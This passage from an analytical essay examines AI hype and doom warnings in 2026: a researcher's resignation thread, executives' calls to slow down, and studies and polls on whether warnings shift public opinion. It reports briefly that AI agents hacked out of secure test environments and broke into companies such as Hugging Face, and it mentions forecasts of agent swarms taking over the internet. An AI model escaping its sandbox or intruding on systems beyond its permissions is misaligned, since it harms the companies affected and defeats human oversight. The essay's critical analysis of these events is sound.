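Paid promotion and contagion may explain some of those views, but people would also have shared such posts if the products had impressed them, and view counts can't distinguish between these explanations. UnHerd's conclusion that "the illusion is actually the product" became hard to defend after that summer's break-ins, so some sceptics also needed correcting in this wave.

### Why fear and promise rise together

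Hopes and fears about AI grow together because both assume that very powerful machines are near. In February 2023 Altman expressed both when he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, "and hopeful, and scary", project in human history.

Bold predictions about AI came with warnings of danger long before OpenAI. After the 1958 press event, an Oklahoma newspaper announced that the Navy had designed a Frankenstein monster. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would then educate itself to genius level within months. In Quotewise's version of the quotation, Minsky goes on to warn that once computers took control "we might never get it back", and that they might keep people as pets.

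Minsky denied the quotations. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot the article described, also criticised the article heavily, although one of them, Charles Rosen, remembered fondly that "we got a lot of notoriety from it!" The passage is poor evidence of what Minsky predicted, though it does show what *Life* told its readers in 1970. Anyone who quotes it as a typical expert's forecast should at least mention the denial.

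Audétat thinks that fear can sell a technology better than hope. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Within months, this had become a headline that 47% of all jobs "will be automated by 2034". A 2014 Pew study in which experts' predictions of lost jobs were balanced by predictions of new ones got almost no attention. Audétat argues that after decades of promised cures and abundance, people no longer found optimistic predictions credible, so pessimistic ones attracted more attention. The excitement faded in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

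His article also shows how someone who studies hype can dismiss too much. He describes stories about general AI as disconnected from computer science, and the journal accepted the article two days after ChatGPT came out.

The expert-systems boom fits the pattern less well. The fear that drove American spending then was mostly fear of Japan, and few people worried that expert systems, which did jobs such as checking computer orders, would take over.

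### Where the comparison with past winters fails

Earlier AI winters came when machines could not do most of what their promoters had promised. The perceptron of 1958 could tell left from right, while the agents of 2026 can complete long software tasks and break into companies' computers. At the growth rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of the tasks AI agents can finish grew about 32-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and February 2026. For a winter like that of the 1970s to happen again, people would have to lose interest in systems that already do useful work.

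ChatGPT doesn't fit Gartner's description of a boom either. Linden and Fenn write that hype normally peaks when products perform poorly and almost nobody has adopted them, but ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users while the excitement was still growing.

The failed predictions are better evidence of how well people forecast AI than of what machines can do. Simon and Good knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive at the time, and they were wrong by decades. Better technology has not obviously made insiders better at predicting dates, including dates for extinction.

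The sources of funding have also changed. For ten years from 1964, the Pentagon's research agency supplied about three quarters of American AI funding, so a few disillusioned officials could cut off most of the field's money. No single report could cut off today's private investment. But private investment creates larger obligations, and Hendrix observes that the trillions of dollars going into AI both require hype and add to it. If revenue arrives later than the bills for data centres, AI companies could go bankrupt while their models are still improving, much as many internet companies failed after 2000 while the internet kept growing.

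## How does a wave of alarm change what experts say?

The alarm of September 2026 built up in about a week, whereas earlier waves of AI hype took months or years. Much of the alarm appeared in dated public posts, so we can compare what each person wrote with what others repeated.

### The employees' letter of July

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that OpenAI later traced to its own models. There were also nationwide protests against data centres that month, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed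 it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports more than 1,300 signatories.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down, a more modest request than a slowdown. Some of them were far more senior than Jacob Coxon, yet the letter drew a far smaller reaction than his resignation did six weeks later.

### Tuesday to Thursday: the resignation

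On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That evening Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X.

In the first post he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He then predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything", and wrote the sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Near the end he suggested that preventing a global race might take a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

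As evidence, Coxon cited recent progress in AI and fears that executives had expressed in private. Outsiders could check only the progress. He offered no support for his claim that no other human activity is as dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* responded with two other candidates for the most dangerous activity, a war involving the world's largest nuclear arsenal and the burning of fossil fuels.

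On 10 September, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced the post about AI killing everyone, that post had 24.1 million views and the thread's first post had more than 100 million. By 13 September the first post had 169 million, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Most people who saw the resignation therefore probably didn't read the rest of the thread, including the part about what to do.

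The launch was at least partly planned. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The blogger paddo takes this as a sign of an ordinary press embargo, and points out that it is irrelevant to whether Coxon's colleagues agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger said that night that there was a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans, but he gave no calculation for the figure. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also said that present models pose little risk, which Tom's Hardware omitted from its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) erred toward understatement, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero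 chance", a phrase that would also describe a chance of one in a billion. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his criticism *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, although Hubinger had made an estimate, not a threat.

In the summary above his post, paddo wrote that Hubinger had put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade". Hubinger had said "within the next decade". The change cuts the period from ten years to about four, which makes the claim much stronger.

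Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Nolan quoted the sentence without the words in brackets, which turned a claim about a range of disasters into one about extinction alone.

Marks offered more evidence than Coxon or Hubinger but described it loosely. He wrote that models from "multiple developers" had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Only OpenAI's models had broken out, because the other developers' models already had internet access. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

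On Wednesday Coxon gave an interview that made his accusation more specific. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This is consistent with his thread if racing is itself irresponsible, but readers of the first post could easily have thought he had seen this happen. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) made that mistake more likely by referring to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", although he had spent most of those years at OpenAI.

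Coxon also told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

The same day, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in its prospectus (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). The risk did appear there seven weeks later, but lawyers' caution made this an easy test to pass.

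### Saturday to Monday: the swarm and the slowdown

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for the industry to slow down. His most quoted sentence was about a more capable version of the group of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. As worded in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, such a group "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in six to 12 months.

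Amodei forecast what a swarm would be able to do, but other outlets turned this into a forecast of what would happen. The headline *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) dropped the words "be capable of". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", which gave the early end of his range and omitted the late one. The summer's break-in showed what a swarm had done to one company, and Amodei extrapolated from that to the entire internet.

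Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed slower development the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that all four labs took this position within nine hours, and describes it as putting safety before growth, even at a cost. "Hit the brakes" was too strong, because Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he committed Anthropic to only the first of the three steps in his plan. OpenAI had also told reporters on the Tuesday that it was already training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. By 16 September, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) was reporting that the agreement would be hard to put into practice.

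Coxon's thread may have affected when the four men spoke and how large their audience was more than what they said. Executives of rival companies rarely agree on anything within nine hours unless somebody has prepared the agreement, and Amodei attributed his essay to the events of the summer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also voiced concern on the Sunday before Coxon resigned.

On Sunday Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He shared Coxon's view of the danger but disagreed about the remedy, which Coxon had suggested could include a temporary ban. The same day, the engineer Bryan Cantrill argued in an essay that technologists who spread such fear are being irresponsible. On Monday, the day President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", another engineer, Gold (2026), objected to the 10% figure in *Please stop quantifying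 your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold argued that people who hear such a number from a head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction.

### The people who gave measured answers

The most careful short statement of the week came from Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted both of his sentences. In 25 words, Christiano said that he expects the loss of control but only that mass death could follow. He gave no date or evidence, but his statement shows that a conditional warning can fit in a post.

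That week, Hall asked security specialists about the break-ins for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He declined to predict the future and said alignment looked much harder than his own work. He thought that if the immediate problem is agents touching systems they shouldn't, better security is the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. People built today's defences against human attackers, who have to sleep, and she thought 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

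The two specialists discussed only the incidents on record, which is what they were qualified to judge, and neither said that extinction was likely or that it was impossible. Their answers leave that question open, because better security against today's agents might not hold against a superintelligence.

Some journalists were careful too. On the PBS *NewsHour* (transcript published by TPT), the presenter Geoff Bennett pointed out that the 10% referred to a theoretical chain of events involving a much more capable future system. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar agreed and added that what would happen was highly uncertain.

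Magazines and broadcasters rarely publish audience figures for single items, so it is hard to say how many people such explanations reached. View counts on X allow a cruder comparison. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows this reply with 20,300 views, about one for every 8,300 views of Coxon's first post. But replies usually reach fewer people than the posts they answer, and this one was not a measured assessment, since Bremmer didn't address Coxon's argument and, according to Coxon, misstated how long he had been in the job.

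### How attention may distort what experts say

Experts may change their tone during a wave of alarm because they have learned something. In July Anthropic described its models' break-ins mainly as operational failures. In the week Coxon resigned, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. By then it had found a fourth case and studied all four more closely, which is a good reason to change an interpretation. Attention can also change what experts say, or what the public hears from them, without any new evidence.

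There is good evidence that editors and readers favour the most quotable people. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had tried different headlines on the same stories. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of readers who clicked by about 2.3%. The coverage of Hubinger and Marks fits this pattern, since their alarming words were repeated more widely than their qualifications. This mechanism changes which experts the public hears, and which part of their statements, even if no expert changes their mind.

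A speaker who sees mild warnings ignored may also choose stronger words next time. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's language was harsher and drew about 28 times as many. But Mrinank Sharma also used strong language when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew only about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and senior staff still at the company backed Coxon's warning. Strong words therefore don't reliably attract attention, and although it is plausible that AI researchers escalate to get it, nobody has shown that they do.

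Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

Fear of a label can keep experts quiet. Those who worry about extinction may be called doomers, and those who work for AI companies may also be called shills. One post by Hubinger drew both kinds of suspicion. Axios says people widely treated it as either a communications gaffe or fear marketing before Anthropic's share offering. The evidence that anyone holds back is testimony. In a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible"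 but express fear in private. Marks's remark about senior employees also suggests that people hold back.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the week a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden a belief see others admit to it and then speak up too. The speed of the replies supports him. But several of these people had warned in public for years. A year earlier, Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly, so he wasn't hiding that he was worried. A proper test would compare researchers' public statements with their own answers in a confidential survey. It would need to include sceptics, who may also keep quiet if they work among worried colleagues.

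Experts might also sort themselves into camps, with each person adopting all of their side's opinions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an ordinary manager, who uses AI to write better emails, with an Anthropic scientist who works with the newest models all day and spends evenings discussing with like-minded friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Someone in the scientist's position has seen things the manager hasn't, but rarely hears a good objection. This contrast only illustrates how camps might form. Field's survey did find two clusters of opinion among AI experts, but they overlapped heavily, and the participants were questioned only once. Showing that a wave of alarm drives experts apart would require questioning the same people before and after it. In September, the most visible movement was toward agreement, as four rival executives took the same position.

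The last mechanism is loss of trust after warnings that don't come true. The evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that earlier false alarms did little to stop people in the Carolinas from evacuating before hurricanes. When a storm misses, officials can explain why, and residents can see that the storm was real. But when the predicted date of an AI catastrophe passes without one, one side will say that the danger was imaginary, and the other will say that people averted it or that it is merely late.

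There are signs of fatigue with AI warnings, but no measurements of it. After Sharma resigned, PC Gamer quoted a commentator who joked that the AI safety resignation letter was now "a distinct literary genre". Yet the next famous letter, Coxon's, drew far more attention than Sharma's, which suggests that repeated warnings had not simply worn people out. The attention doesn't show that people trusted him.

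Amodei had complained in January about an earlier swing, from exaggerated doom in 2023 and 2024 to talk of little but opportunity. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "the technology itself doesn't care about what is fashionable". His swarm forecast covers March to September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by the end of that period, few critics will remember that he had only said one could be capable of it.

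### What climate scientists learned about being honest and effective

Climate scientists have faced the same problem for decades. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists are in a double bind. They owe people the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also want to reduce a danger, and for that they need public support, which they get by making simple, dramatic statements to the media. He said that each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have quoted the passage ever since, often without its last sentence, as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate.

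Schneider advised backing up a short statement with longer ones, from an opinion piece to a book, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. The same advice applies to AI. Amodei backed his sentence about swarms with an essay, and Coxon backed his with seven posts and some interviews. But Hubinger put his most important qualification in a follow-up that many people never saw.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, argued that climate scientists had understated climate change more often than they had exaggerated it, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, and accusations of alarmism make them more cautious still. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a range for future sea-level rise in its 2007 report. The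 range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists could not yet model them well, so the top of the range was not the worst case.

There are hints of the same bias in AI. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called worrying behaviours rudimentary a few months before agents broke into Hugging Face. A calm statement can therefore be as wrong as an alarming one. But the comparison with climate science is limited. Academic climate scientists gained little from dramatic claims and risked their reputations by making them, while many people who warn about AI work for companies that may benefit from seeming to build something immensely powerful. Climate scientists could also check old projections against tide gauges and thermometers. Researchers can check forecasts of AI capabilities,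 but they can't usefully check forecasts of extinction.

The IPCC also responded by adopting a fixed vocabulary for probability. Its authors use "very likely" only for a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" for at most 33%, "very unlikely" for at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. Separately, they rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. They normally give a probability only for findings in which they have high confidence.

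The IPCC's likelihood terms would work badly for AI without numbers beside them. On its scale, Hubinger's figure makes human extinction within ten years "unlikely", assuming he meant less than a third, and the median AI researcher's 5% makes extinction or something similar "very unlikely". Both terms sound reassuring, although few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. People misread the terms even when they are used for climate change. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than 90%, and recommended printing the numbers beside the words.

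The separate rating for confidence would be more useful. Gold complained that the 10% sounds like the product of an established science, while Axios suggests that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. "More than 10%, with low confidence" would have told the public both the estimate and how uncertain it was. A strict IPCC author would give no number at all, since the evidence is thin and experts disagree. That would be more scrupulous, but it would hide that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company thinks the chance is above 10%, which the public has good reason to want to know.

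## Do doom warnings change what the public believes?

Experiments have shown that a warning about AI can change what people say they believe a few minutes after reading it, though the effects were mostly modest. Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI, but not how much of that worry comes from warnings.

### Doom headlines and present harms

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in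 advance so that they couldn't later pick whichever ones the data supported.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, with one topic per group. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the writing style was similar across topics.

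People who read the doom headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and nobody else moved. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

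The doom headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they raised it slightly. The main evidence of a reduction came from the second study, where people who had read about doom rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger and collected more ratings from each person, found no such drop.

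This is good evidence against a large and immediate distraction effect. The paper's title says these narratives "do not distract", which is a stronger claim than the one in the results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants also answered right after reading, so the studies don't show how months of front-page warnings would affect people. A harder test would make participants choose between dangers, because attention is limited and a rating scale lets them give every danger a high score.

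In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale is poorly suited to comparing harms that differ in severity as much as misinformation and human extinction.

### A longer warning, and humanlike words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version used humanlike words, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read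 excerpts from articles about severe dangers, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

The warning gave people a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured how strong the evidence was with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to extinction. Views on AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

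Of the two positive results, the one about society is more solid, because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing, they asked different questions the second time, in the same order for everyone, and had no comparison group that read something else. Some of the drop in confidence could therefore come from the questions rather than the reading.

Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording made little or no difference to almost everything they measured. This is somewhat reassuring about headlines in which a model "lied" or "blackmailed" someone, since it suggests readers respond more to what happened than to the choice of verb. But the experiment used mild humanlike words, and words that imply bad motives, like "scheming", might have a larger effect. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading.

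The paper also reports strong evidence that people who had read the warning then described a chatbot in more humanlike terms themselves. But the Bayes factor for this result is 2.7, about the same as one the paper calls weak elsewhere.

### An evening at Harvard

The largest shift in stated risk came from the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where much of the audience was already worried. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match before and after answers for 89 of them. In about an hour, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

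The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from broad ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times.

| How much they had already heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
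|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The experts' row is weak evidence because it covers only ten self-rated experts, two of whom moved down and eight of whom did not move.

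The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the newcomers still held their new views a week later. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may still lean his way when they vote on their phones. The 70% figure comes from people who chose to spend an evening on this subject, so reporting it as public opinion would be misleading.

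### Which messages make people want to act?

Campaigners care more about whether people will act than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people most likely to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

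Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, at fourth out of six.

The authors work in advocacy, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated purpose is to find ways to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. But they had already concluded from psychology and earlier polls that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people, and they present the test as validation of that conclusion. Nobody in the study signed a petition or called anyone. A theme's rank can also depend on a single sentence. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and three different sentences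 about extinction might have done better.

Part of their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, which is hard to reconcile with the enormous audience that Coxon's warnings drew in September 2026. Their other explanation, which has held up better, is that people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own experience. Work is familiar to most people in a way that an AI takeover is not.

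Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales, this study made people choose between harms. They chose the nearer harms over extinction, which came last. If three years of talk about extinction had crowded out other concerns, it should have placed higher. Individuals seem able to worry about both extinction and nearer harms. Whether governments and funders can attend to both is a separate question, because they have budgets to divide.

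### How many people say they are worried?

Americans give pollsters very different answers about human extinction depending on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say they are somewhat concerned.

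In November 2023, 43% of Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Some of the 30-point gap may be real change over three years, but the wording probably explains a good part of it. YouGov's 2026 survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found only 41% concerned that any technology, including AI, would end the human race. In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

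Fewer people call extinction likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken in late May and early June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A journalist could therefore cite a real poll to report that either a quarter or three quarters of Americans fear extinction.

Broader questions about AI give more consistent results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% took it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good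 in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm while 34% said good.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join can give badly wrong results. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, so changes between its polls are probably more trustworthy than the figures in any single poll.

The polls also show that people who worry about AI aren't necessarily worried about machines escaping control. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight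 in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who may want AI to slow down as much as Amodei does, but for a different reason. He was picturing self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

Few people want to stop AI for good. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47% said they should slow down, the most popular of four options, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people prefer slowing development to stopping it.

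### Concerned when asked

People who say they are concerned about AI when a pollster raises the subject may never think about it otherwise. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

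The Argument's poll shows the same gap within individuals. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not list it. About 2% did both, so about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Saying that AI will probably cause extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

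Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react to the Supreme Court overturning *Roe v. Wade*. That is plausible, but it may also be that many of the 27% don't hold a firm belief about extinction. The public's estimates of extinction depend heavily on the format of the question, so people who answer "likely" may be reporting how they feel about AI more than making a forecast. Others may sincerely expect extinction but think politicians can't do anything about it.

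Both surveys came before the July 2026 break-ins and the September warnings, so more people may name AI as a top issue now.

### Has concern risen with the warnings?

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. The best series comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

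The jump came in the year the heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement, but tens of millions of people were also trying ChatGPT that year. The figure did not change over the next three years of warnings, though the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 10% to 9%. Pew's latest survey was in June 2026, too early to measure the effect of the summer's events.

In another series, which Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University, Americans' attitudes towards AI had, by contrast, improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 said so. Nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The survey took place in May, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation,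 so neither can explain the change. And if warnings of doom were the main influence on opinion, attitudes would probably not have improved in 2024 and 2025, when the warnings continued.

Concern has risen outside the United States too. The share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

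The clearest case of concern rising after a warning comes from Britain. For six years, YouGov (2023) had tracked what Britons saw as the top threats to human survival, and in 2023 the share who named AI rose by ten points. The rise came soon after the extinction statement, which was also about human survival. But YouGov also mentions the spread of ChatGPT that year, and a poll can't separate the effects of the two.

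Worry about extinction has also become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups could have heard the same warnings over those three years, but people may follow different news, or judge a warning partly by which politicians agree with it. Later that September, in the week after Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

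### What the polls can't say about cause

Some reporters credited the warnings with changing public opinion. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, covered a Politico poll from the week after Coxon resigned, and the article's description said that most Americans "are buying" what AI leaders say about their technology destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported more soberly that about two thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified. A single poll taken after a warning also can't show that the warning persuaded anyone, because it doesn't measure what the same people thought beforehand.

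Quinnipiac asked the same question about AI's effect on daily life before and after the wave of alarm. In March, 55% expected more harm than good, and in September 53% did. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into several companies and rival executives called for a slowdown. The similar results are evidence against the idea that the alarm made people more negative about AI in general. But views about extinction could have changed a great deal without affecting what people expect from AI in their own daily lives.

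Too much else happened at the same time to isolate the effect of the warnings. People were hearing about real break-ins as well as predictions. Many were worried about jobs, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports majority opposition to building more of them, but people can oppose a nearby data centre without having a view on superintelligence. Public unease can also increase coverage of the warnings, since editors give them more space when readers are already worried.

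The people giving the warnings are not widely trusted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people who distrust these leaders may still believe an executive who says his own product is dangerous, because it sounds like an admission. Others may already have been worried about AI because they distrusted the executives.

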